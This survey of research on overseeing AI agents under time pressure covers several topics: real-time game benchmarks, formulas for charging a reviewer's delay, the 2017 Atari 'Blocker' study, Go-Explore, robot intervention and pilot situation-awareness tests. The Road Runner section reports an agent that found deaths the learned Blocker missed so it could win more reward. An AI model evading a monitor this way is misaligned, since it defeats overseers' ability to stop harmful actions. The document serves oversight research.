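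At 0.0473 seconds per token, the steps in these games last 3 to 25 minutes. That is severe time pressure for R1 but almost none for a person, who could easily judge one move of Snake in three minutes. A study of human overseers would need much shorter steps.

Wen and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare different companies' models. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the same sentence may count as more tokens for one model than for another. The models also take different amounts of time per token. The gym is meant for comparing ways of using one model or one family of models.

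### Training an agent under time pressure

R1 did not learn to reason in a world that keeps changing while it thinks. This raises the objection a commenter made to Leong's experiment, that a slowed agent is off-policy and looks weaker than it has to be. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly by training copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to play Frogger and Snake with and without time pressure.

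In their Frogger, the agent crosses a small board while cars slide along the rows. In Snake, it has to eat five pieces of food without hitting a wall, a boulder or itself. Each game has three variants for training and a fourth that the agent meets only in the test. The new Frogger task is to cross the road and come back to the starting square, and the new Snake task is to eat five numbered pieces in order. The training method has three parts:

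- The agent practises in games that keep running while it reasons, with rewards based on how those games turn out.
- Each new state goes into the agent's context as soon as the world moves, even in the middle of its reasoning, so it can change its mind before it acts.
- The world starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up on a fixed schedule until it reaches the pace of the test.

If the target is 50 tokens per step, the schedule shortens each step by about 19% after every 40 rounds of training and takes 640 rounds in total.

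Schneider and colleagues tested agents at paces from 400 down to 50 tokens per step, equivalent to slowing the agent eightfold relative to its world. Between those two paces, agents trained in a synchronous environment lost at least 97% of their reward on every task. Agents trained with the full method lost 18% on new layouts of the familiar tasks and 31% on the new tasks. AgileThinker, built on the synchronously trained agent, lost 60% on the new layouts and 52% on the new tasks.

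They also trained agents with a simpler method, which cuts off the reasoning at the end of every step and forces an action. On the Frogger round trip, the three kinds of agent won this share of their games:

| Tokens per step | Synchronous training | Forced action every step | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
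| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The synchronously trained agent lost every one of these games because a car hit it while it was still thinking. The agent that had to act at every step lost only through bad moves. With the full method, 19.0% of games at the fastest pace ended while the agent was thinking and 11.7% ended with a bad move.

### How far this supports the off-policy objection

These results support the objection well, at least for simple games. After 640 rounds of suitable training, the small model wins most of its games despite an eightfold slowdown. Someone who tested only the synchronously trained version would conclude that the slowdown makes it harmless. The training used just two graphics processors, so a developer who relied on slowness as a safeguard could not assume that retraining would be too expensive for others.

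The percentages make the contrast look somewhat starker than it is, because the synchronously trained agent was already doing badly at 400 tokens per step. Its win rate on the round trip fell by 49.2 points. The best agent at each pace gives an estimate of V\*, the highest win rate that any agent could reach. That estimate fell from 97.2% to 69.3%, or by 27.9 points. In the notation used for Leong's games,

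49.2 = 27.9 + 21.3

Even the best agents lost 27.9 points, and the unprepared agent lost another 21.3. Lack of preparation therefore explains a little under half of that agent's drop. It explains much more of the agent's weakness, since the agent scored 48 points below the best one at the gentle pace and 69 points below it at the fast one. Better training methods might also shrink the 27.9-point loss, since nobody has shown that 69.3% is the limit.

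Some of the improvement came from how the agent received information. Schneider and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time in Snake and averaged the reward over three paces. Across the familiar and new tasks, synchronous training earned about 7% of the maximum reward. Practising in real time raised this to 55%, passing on new states while the agent reasoned raised it to 65%, and gradually increasing the pace raised it to 82%. Practice made the largest difference, but an agent in Leong's position, which receives no new information until it has replied, would have missed part of the gain.

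Leong answered the objection by predicting that reasoning models would notice their own slowness and adapt without training. The early evidence is unfavourable. The Freeway prompt that Wen and colleagues gave to R1 describes the traffic but not the token allowance, so R1 had little chance to adapt. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model with a built-in control for how long it thinks, and set the control to match the length of a step. It often went over its budget anyway, and its Freeway score fell from 0.93 at 32,000 tokens per step to 0.09 at 8,000 and zero at 4,000. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fairly small model from 2025, and a much stronger model that reads an explanation of the clock might well pace itself better, which would be easy to test.

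The games may also penalize slow agents less than most real work would. Crossing a road on a board of 60 squares takes only a short stretch of reasoning, but a task that needs thousands of tokens of thought before each useful action might leave a slow agent far behind even after ideal training. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games, so it is still unknown how their percentages change with task difficulty. Their gradual schedule also requires control over the pace of the world, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

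### A simulated phone

*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes a platform that simulates everyday computer work with a running clock. Its main environment imitates a smartphone, with 12 apps for tasks such as messaging, email, scheduling, shopping and booking taxis, and 101 tools for using them. The apps contain invented but consistent records of a person's life, so the people in the emails also appear in the contacts.

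Everything that happens on the phone is an event with a time attached. Scenario writers can schedule an event for a fixed moment, such as a friend's message one minute after the start, or have it follow an earlier event, such as a reply to an email that the agent sent. The program keeps the events in a queue and runs them in order of time. The simulated clock advances while the agent reasons, so a message may arrive before the agent has finished thinking about the last one. The agent receives the notification at the start of its next step.

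The clock stops between turns, when the agent has reported back and is waiting for its user. If the agent decides to wait, the program jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes.

Several of these features suit oversight research. The environment behaves the same way whenever it starts from the same state and seed, and it logs every event. A developer can also jump back to an earlier point in a run, edit the agent's reasoning or next action, and replay from there. A researcher could use this to fork a run just before an overseer's correction.

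*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used the platform to test language models on 1,120 scenarios, including 160 that depend on timing. In one, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who is ordering the taxi, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The timed scenarios last up to five minutes, and a timed action counts if it comes between five seconds early and 25 seconds late.

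This clock counts the time a model takes to reply, so an overloaded or broken server could ruin a test. Froger and colleagues therefore pause the simulation during a response and then move its clock forward by a matching amount. The same method would suit a human overseer, with the clock moving forward after each review by whatever delay the experiment calls for.

### The same tasks with thinking time free

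Froger and colleagues ran the timed scenarios twice, once with the usual clock and once in an "instant" mode in which thinking takes no simulated time. This change alone moved GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5, set to reason at length, rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which replies faster, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

This isolates the effect of slowness, because the tasks and the model stay the same and only the time charged for thinking changes. Even when GPT-5 was charged no time for thinking, it failed nearly two thirds of the timed scenarios, so slowness can't explain those failures.

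Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks and hurt it with timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Tasks with many actions and no deadline | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

An overseer would face the same trade-off, since a careful review is more likely to catch a mistake but may come too late to help. These figures suggest that the best length of review depends on the deadline, so researchers should test an overseer at more than one setting.

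Some timed scenarios call for several actions in quick succession, but the agent could take only one per step. Froger and colleagues tested whether this limit was holding the models back by letting them take several actions at once. For GPT-5 on the low setting, this saved an average of 207 seconds per timed scenario, but saving time helps only if the agent then meets the deadline. Its score went from 2.3% to 1.0%, a difference within the range of chance.

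The scores are for models from 2025 and do not show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. They also depend on how fast the servers ran the models. If GPT-5's provider had served it twice as fast, its score on timed tasks might have risen without any change to the model. A token clock avoids this problem but ignores real differences in speed, so it is better suited to studying the agent's reasoning than to studying a complete product.

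In another group of scenarios, the main agent can't use the apps directly and has to send requests to other agents that control them. Researchers can use models of different strengths for the two roles. These scenarios involve delegation, but no one in them is assigned to stop harmful requests.

### A misleading comparison between paused and running games

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial video games from the 1990s to test language models that can read images. The models see the screen and press buttons or move the mouse, without access to the game's internal data. The full test runs in real time, and the models were so slow that the game had often changed before they acted. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a Lite version that pauses the game while the model thinks. The best models completed 0.48% of the full test and 1.6% of the Lite version.

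Pausing did not raise the per-game scores of the two best models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With or without pausing, both scored 4.8% on *Kirby's Dream Land* and zero on every other game. Their average was higher in the Lite version, which pauses the game, only because that version covers three games (*Doom II*, *Kirby* and a *Zelda* game), while the full test covers those three and seven others. The same 4.8% averages to 1.6% over three games and 0.48% over ten.

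Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand how far into each game the models got, which gives a fairer comparison. Averaged over the same three games, progress was as follows:

| Model | Game keeps running | Game pauses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 1.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.02% | 2.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03% | 2.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.22% | 1.22% |
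| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.96% | 1.22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.22% | 1.44% |

In these results, only GPT-4o improved much with pauses, although Zhang and colleagues say that every model did considerably better. GPT-4o improved mostly because it reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby* only when the game paused. Each model played each game once per version, so this could easily be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same checkpoint in four of five attempts at the running version. The instructions for the Game Boy games also differed slightly, with button presses of about a quarter of a second in the running version and half a second in the paused one.

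The models mostly failed for reasons that extra time could not fix. One kept shooting at a dead enemy in *Doom II* until it ran out of ammunition. Several tried to leave a room in *Zelda* by walking down, wherever they were standing, because the door was at the bottom of the screen. To measure how much worse an agent does when the environment keeps running while it thinks, researchers need a task it can do when the environment pauses.

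These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A stronger agent would make the comparison more informative, as long as it played the same games several times in each version.

### Charging an overseer to the same clock

Adding an overseer to one of these simulations would be simple in principle. The program would send each proposed action to the overseer, count the overseer's thinking too, and apply the action once the overseer approved it. But the choice of what the clock counts would matter more than it does with a single agent.

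Wen and colleagues count only the tokens a model writes, because reading takes little time compared with writing a long answer. An overseer often does the opposite. It may read thousands of tokens of plans and logs and then write a single word of approval, which would make its review almost free on this clock. A weak overseer is also usually a smaller model than the agent and may write faster, so charging both the same amount per token would make it seem too slow. And if the overseer runs a test or searches the web before it decides, a token clock misses that delay completely. A fairer charge for each party would be

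time = a · (tokens written) + b · (tokens read) + (time spent on tools)

with a and b measured separately for each model on the hardware in use. A human overseer has no tokens to count, so the experimenter would charge seconds directly. At the speed that Wen and colleagues measured, ten seconds of human thought is worth about 210 tokens. In a world that moves every 50 tokens, four steps would pass before the person answered.

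In a hypothetical simulation, the world moves every 2,000 tokens. The agent needs 1,500 tokens to choose an action, and the overseer needs another 1,500 to review it. For simplicity, each token takes the same amount of simulated time, whoever writes it.

Without an overseer, the agent finishes with 500 tokens to spare and acts at every step. With one, the action isn't ready until 3,000 tokens have gone by. The world moves at 2,000 with the default action, and the approved action takes effect at 4,000. If the agent waits for each verdict before it thinks again, half of everything it does is the default action. In general, an action that takes A tokens to choose and R to review, in a world with steps of D tokens, takes effect at update number

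n = (A + R) / D, rounded up

and n − 1 default actions come before it. Here (1,500 + 1,500) / 2,000 is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. A rejection costs more. The agent needs another 1,500 tokens for a new proposal and the overseer another 1,500 to check it, so the replacement takes effect at 6,000, after two default actions.

The experimenter could organise the work in several ways:

| Arrangement | Agent's chosen actions take effect | State on which the agent based them |
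|---|---|---|
| No overseer | At every update | Current |
| Agent waits for each verdict | At every second update | One update old |
| Agent prepares the next action during the review | At every update after the first | One update old |
| Overseer has only 500 tokens | At every update | Current |
| Review comes after the action | At every update | Current, but a bad action has a full step to do harm |

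Preparing the next action during the review keeps the agent busy, but it requires enough hardware to run both models at once. If the models share 2,000 tokens per step, they can complete at most two reviewed actions every three steps. The agent also has to choose each action before it sees the effect of the previous one, and start again if the overseer rejects an action that its next plan depends on.

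The default action needs to be chosen with particular care because it is the only action the overseer never reviews. A slow overseer mainly wastes time if the default is to stand still, as in Overcooked, but it can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent if the default is to keep going, as in Snake.

An experimenter could use Gaia2's instant mode to separate judgement from speed by running the same scenarios twice, once with the overseer's thinking taking no simulated time and once with that time counted. Mistakes that the overseer misses in both runs are failures of judgement. If it catches a mistake only when thinking takes no time, then in the timed run it either reached the right verdict too late or had to cut its review short.

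## Atari games with a human who can block actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to cause or nearly cause a catastrophe before it learns to avoid it. In three Atari games, a human overseer blocked the agent's catastrophic actions before they reached the game, until a program could take over.

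At each step, the overseer sees the state of the game, s, and the agent's proposed action, a. If the overseer considers the action catastrophic, the game receives a safe action a\* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r\* in place of the usual reward. The program records every pair (s, a) and whether the overseer blocked it. The experiment had three phases:

1. For 4.5 hours, a new agent learned to play a slowed-down game while a person watched and blocked catastrophic actions.
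2. The game paused while a neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. They don't report the frame rate of the slowed game, but if each observation covered four frames, as in their Space Invaders setup, it ran at about a twelfth of its normal speed. At full speed, the agent would have proposed a new action every 67 milliseconds. They assume that a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to judge an action, so nobody could have checked every one without slowing the game.

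The experiment therefore tested whether a person could recognise a bad move, but not whether they could keep up with normal play. Saunders and colleagues rule out their method for tasks that are inherently fast. They also warn that slowing a task down for the overseer may make the agent learn too slowly to be practical.

### Catastrophes in three games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as one:

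| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chose again | One per 10,000 frames |

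Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames, and the Blocker reduced that rate by a factor of 50. The agents still learned to play well in Pong and Space Invaders.

These catastrophes were easy to oversee because the agent could avoid each one at the last moment. The overseers, two of the researchers, needed no skill at the games. Preventing the agent from losing a point in Pong would have been much harder, since the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

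The researchers also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes. After the human phase, one group of agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but their actions were not blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them completely.

In Pong, an agent under the Blocker still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games after long training because it kept forgetting what it had learned. When the researchers turned learning off, the rate fell to 3, and to zero if the agent also always chose its preferred action. Always choosing the preferred action didn't help while learning was on. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need a Blocker permanently, even after it has behaved well for a long time.

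The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that it had not seen in training. One of these agents had earned rewards for moving into the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped all its attempts to enter.

### How the agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. An agent can score higher by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. The agent therefore had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker would miss.

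The first version of the Blocker reported in detail kept the death rate very low until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker allowed this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

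Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames in the training data and spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled ones. A Blocker retrained on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but an agent that plays 16 million frames at the lower rate still dies about 1,600 times.

The failure also shows why accuracy on past examples is a weak test of a learned overseer. The Blocker did well on the situations in its training data, but the agent kept learning and reached situations that data didn't cover. The researchers suggest bringing the person back to label more examples as the agent's behaviour changes, which would take more human time.

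### How much human time blocking takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t · ρ · N

Here C is the total time, t is the average time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

C = 0.8 · 166 · 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

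Training a Blocker takes the overseer much longer when the agent rarely misbehaves. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that well behaved, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days without a break.

The formula gives an even longer time for Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. Agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would have to watch for two and a half years without sleep. Even at 0.1 seconds, it would take 116 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to such games. Agents have improved greatly since 2017 and would reach new rooms sooner, but this doesn't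 shorten the wait for a rare mistake.

Being able to choose the agent's starting position saved a lot of time in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the left edge, where it risked no penalty. The researchers estimated that collecting examples under the other two barriers would take 70 hours. Instead, they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which kept the human phase short.

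Another proposal was to let the overseer take breaks while the agent is far from danger. This is safe only if the program that calls the overseer back never misses a new kind of catastrophe. In tasks that can wait, the program could block any unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later.

### Why an emulator suits this work

Saunders and colleagues used a modified version of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard platform for Atari research. ALE runs the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The game moves forward only when a program calls the function "act", as the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* shows. An overseer therefore has unlimited time to approve or replace each action, as in StarCraft II's stepped mode.

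The console's memory is so small that saving a game also takes little time and storage. A researcher can collect thousands of saved positions and show an overseer only the difficult ones. Copying a whole computer system for a software agent takes much more work.

Without added randomness, the same button presses from the same starting point always produce the same game in the emulator. This is convenient for comparing overseers, but an agent can exploit it by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

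Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a record of every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action in search of a better one. They compared it with DQN, a neural-network agent that chooses actions based on the screen, after 50 million frames of training. They then repeated the test with "sticky actions", the platform's random repeats of the previous action, at the usual probability of 0.25:

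| Game | Brute, exact repetition | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact repetition | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders when the games were deterministic. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. Starting each game after a random number of idle frames works less well, because everything after the start is still predictable and methods like the Brute still do well.

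Memorisation could also make an overseer look better than it is. If an agent always follows one safe route, thousands of games may pass without a catastrophe even though the Blocker was never tested on a difficult decision.

Sticky actions also affect the overseer's own commands. If a paddle is moving down and the overseer orders it up, it has a 25% chance of continuing down for at least one more frame and a 6% chance of continuing for at least two. The overseer therefore has to block slightly early. According to the Farama Foundation, 25% was the highest probability at which human players didn't notice a delay, but they were playing at normal speed. In a game slowed to a twelfth of that speed, each extra frame lasts a fifth of a second, which an overseer could easily see.

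### Saving the game with or without its luck

Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare (2017), in *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual*, describe two kinds of saved state, which treat this randomness differently.

A game with sticky actions is fully resumable only from a state saved with "cloneSystemState", which includes the random-number generator, so the restored game continues exactly as the original would have. "cloneState" leaves the generator out, so games restored from it can diverge.

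Researchers can use the two kinds of saved state to answer different questions about an overseer. Suppose a person blocks a jump in Q\*bert. The researcher can restore the full state and let the jump go ahead under the same random draws to find out whether the block saved a life in that game. To find out how dangerous the jump was in general, the researcher restores the lighter state a hundred times, allows the jump each time, and counts the deaths. If the character dies in 30 of the hundred games, the block was reasonable even if the jump would have succeeded in the original game.

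The manual advises against using the full state for planning. A program that tries out moves from an exact copy of the game can discover which of its future actions will stick and choose moves that work only because it knows this. An AI overseer that looks ahead in this way before approving an action would have the same unfair advantage.

The platform added the ability to save the random-number generator's state in October 2015, a few months after it introduced sticky actions, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026). A 2021 release merged the functions for saving with and without the generator's state into one. It also fixed an error in how the generator started, which had been one of the last obstacles to exact repetition, so researchers may be unable to reproduce older experiments exactly. The same release removed the built-in mode for human players, so anyone who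 wants an overseer to take over the controls has to program that themselves. Since May 2026, the games can also run in a web browser, which could make it easier to recruit remote overseers.

### Go-Explore and the use of saved states

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) relied on saved states to solve games that other learning methods had failed to solve. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of precise actions before it earns any points. Ordinary agents explore by adding random actions to what they have learned, so they often die on the way back to the place they were about to explore.

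Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each picture to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats pictures that look the same at this size as one place. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the saved game at that place.
3. Take up to 100 random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

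The program could also return to a place by replaying the recorded actions from the start, because the same actions always produced the same result in this phase. Restoring the saved state instead reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

The search produces a fixed list of actions, which would fail with sticky actions as the Brute's did. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the best lists as demonstrations to train a neural network. The network started near the end of a demonstration, learned to finish from there with sticky actions on, and then started from earlier and earlier points. It scored an average of 43,763 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods.

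Some researchers questioned whether an agent should be allowed to restore saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that many applications, especially in robotics, train the agent in a simulator, so only the finished agent has to cope with randomness. They accepted that this does not help when an agent must learn in the real world, and proposed training such an agent to return to a chosen place by itself.

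They carried this out in a later version. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trained a network to follow the best known route back to a place and continue exploring from there, without restoring anything. With extra information about rooms and positions, the two versions scored:

| Game | Restoring saved states | Returning by playing | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
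| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,731,645 | 97,728 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 102,571 | 20,093 | 6,463 |

Restoring states helped greatly but wasn't essential, since both versions beat the average human player. More training might also have narrowed the gap, because the scores of the version without restoring were still rising when the runs ended. Even this version can't return to a state it reached by luck. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions guarantees a pair of aces.

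Go-Explore had no overseer, but its archive of saved states could reduce the human time that Saunders and colleagues thought prohibitive. The 2019 search reached an average of 35 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. A person could start from saved states near the ledges and judge 500 observations in each room, which would take about four hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. The Blocker might still fail, as one did in Road Runner, if a trained agent approached a ledge in a way that the random search had not. Before using the Blocker, a researcher could run the search against it to look for such gaps.

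### Blocking robots that cannot wait

Later researchers have applied human intervention mostly to robots, which are harder to pause than an emulator. In the Atari experiment, the overseer saw each proposed action before it happened. *MILE* (2025) explains that this is unrealistic for a robot arm because showing a person a movement without performing it is slow and difficult. The person has to predict what the robot will do and intervene in advance. *MILE* models the decision to intervene as a probability that depends on the person's expectations and on how bad the outcome would be. For example, a person is more likely to step in when the robot is handling a glass jar than a plastic one.

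Pausing also works differently on a robot, because the program stops choosing actions but gravity still acts and objects on the table can keep moving. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the robot's learned program, then guides the arm by hand or with a controller. The system resets the arm's target position to its actual position, which makes a sudden jerk less likely but doesn't guarantee a limit on the force. The person's corrections then become training data.

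*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an extension of the learned Blocker by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe program trained on human demonstrations. This replaces a single blocked action with a sequence of safe ones, so it could help with dangers that the agent can't avoid at the last moment.

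In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a learned function estimates how likely a person would be to intervene, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is high. It asks less often as its behaviour becomes more like the person's. In some earlier methods, the robot asked for help when it was uncertain, so it might not ask if it was confident but wrong in a familiar situation.

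In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. It keeps learning alongside the agent it supervises, whereas the Atari Blocker stayed the same while the game-playing agent changed. A person can also still take over, but in Saunders and colleagues' work the human's role ended after the first phase.

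## Freezing a simulator to question its operator

The Atari overseers needed a slowed-down game to have time to judge each action. Researchers who study pilots and air traffic controllers instead stop their simulators to find out how much the operator knows about what is going on. An operator can get through a quiet half hour with only a vague idea of the situation, and the final score won't show it. The same could happen to a person who approves an AI agent's actions, since most of those actions may be harmless.

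Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A controller who knows the heights and headings of two aircraft has reached the first level. One who realises that their routes cross has reached the second, and one who predicts that they will come too close in four minutes has reached the third.

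Endsley's method of measuring situation awareness, introduced in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (1988), depends on a simulator that can pause. The studies below involved pilots and controllers rather than people supervising AI agents, but a controller's job is similar to an overseer's because controllers watch aircraft that other people fly and give instructions when something is about to go wrong.

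### One freeze, step by step

With an air traffic controller, the method works roughly like this:

1. Before the session, the researchers work out what a controller needs to know to do the task, and write questions about it.
2. At a moment the controller cannot predict, the simulator freezes and the radar display goes blank. The computer stores the true state of the traffic.
3. The controller receives a map of the sector and marks the position of every aircraft in it and just outside it.
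4. The computer asks more questions, chosen at random from the prepared set. One might be which of two named aircraft is lower, and another whether two aircraft will get in each other's way.
5. The display comes back, and the traffic continues from where it stopped.

The computer can mark most answers by comparing them with the stored state, but it has no stored answer to a question about the future. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a description of the method for air traffic research, an experienced observer has to judge at each stop what a person with perfect knowledge would have predicted.

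Suppose a controller places nine of ten aircraft correctly, answers three of four questions about what the situation means, and gets one of four predictions right. The total is 13 out of 18, or 72%, which hides how poorly the controller predicts. Endsley intended researchers to score each level or each question separately.

A study of AI oversight could omit an experienced observer if its environment supports forking. The researcher could ask the overseer where the agent's army will be in a minute, run the simulation forward from the saved state a hundred times with nobody intervening, and count how often the prediction comes true.

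### Whether the freeze disturbs the operator

Endsley tested this with pilots in simulated air combat, in experiments published in 1995. The simulator stopped up to three times in a mission, for up to two minutes at a time, and the stops had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots could also still answer questions five or six minutes into a freeze, with the screens blank.

Critics have argued that questioning controllers with the screen blank tests their memory, which is the wrong thing to test. A controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if it is on the display, and controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them. An overseer with a searchable log of an agent's actions does not need to memorise them either, and may also do badly when questioned without the log.

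The questions may also change what the operator does next. A controller who has just answered a question about two aircraft will probably look at them first when the display returns. Even without a display, the operator can use a two-minute freeze to think through a difficult situation. A freeze could therefore make an operator perform better than usual, and a test for harm to performance would miss this.

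Reviews of the research disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of 14 earlier reviews, attributes this partly to reviewers using the word differently. Some looked for effects on performance and workload, while others were concerned about effects on awareness itself or about interrupting safety-critical work. Nobody can freeze a real aircraft in flight. Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, give this as a reason to look for signs of awareness in brain activity instead (*Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, 2025).

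### Questions while the traffic keeps moving

The main alternative to freezing the simulator is the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM. The researcher asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay on, and measures how long the operator takes to answer. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows exactly where to look, responds quickly.

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used both methods with 12 air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years' experience. Each instructor handled simulated traffic in 30-minute scenarios. Each method had six questions per scenario, three about the present and three about the future, each with two possible answers.

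For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar to answer one question on the laptop. For SPAM, the controller's telephone line rang while the traffic kept moving. Once the controller picked up, an experimenter read out the question and started a timer, which ran until the controller answered.

Durso and colleagues then looked at how well the answers predicted performance. An expert's ratings of the controllers were related to their workload and to their grasp of both the present and the future. Controllers with a better grasp of the future had fewer control actions left to do at the end of a scenario, but, surprisingly, those with a better grasp of the present had more. Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. The finding is tentative, since the study had 12 participants and used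 a lenient statistical threshold of 0.15, but it is a good reason to ask an overseer what an agent will do next as well as what it is doing now.

The same controllers also took a test without pauses or questions. Actors playing pilots and a colleague made planned mistakes, such as reading back an instruction wrongly, and observers timed how long the controller took to correct each one. An oversight experiment can do the same by having the agent attempt something forbidden. This directly measures whether the overseer catches the problem, but a miss doesn't reveal whether they failed to see the action or saw it but misunderstood it.

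### Endsley's comparison and the reply

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two methods across published studies. A method counted as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference that the researchers expected, for example between two displays. Endsley also collected correlations between awareness and performance, and checked whether the questions had disturbed the operators:

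| Measure | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method was sensitive | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload, among those that tested for it | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The SAGAT sensitivity figure comes from 152 studies. In the 64 that used the method as Endsley intended, it was 94%.

These results suggest that stopping the task disturbs people less than questioning them while they work. That is plausible, because a controller questioned by telephone has to answer while handling traffic. Endsley also argues that SPAM partly measures workload. Operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when their awareness is worst.

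Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised the review after it appeared online in 2019. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, about half of which Endsley had left out. The average correlation between awareness and performance across methods fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so awareness accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%.

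Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three tests, the typical number per paper, there is a 79% chance that at least one is significant.

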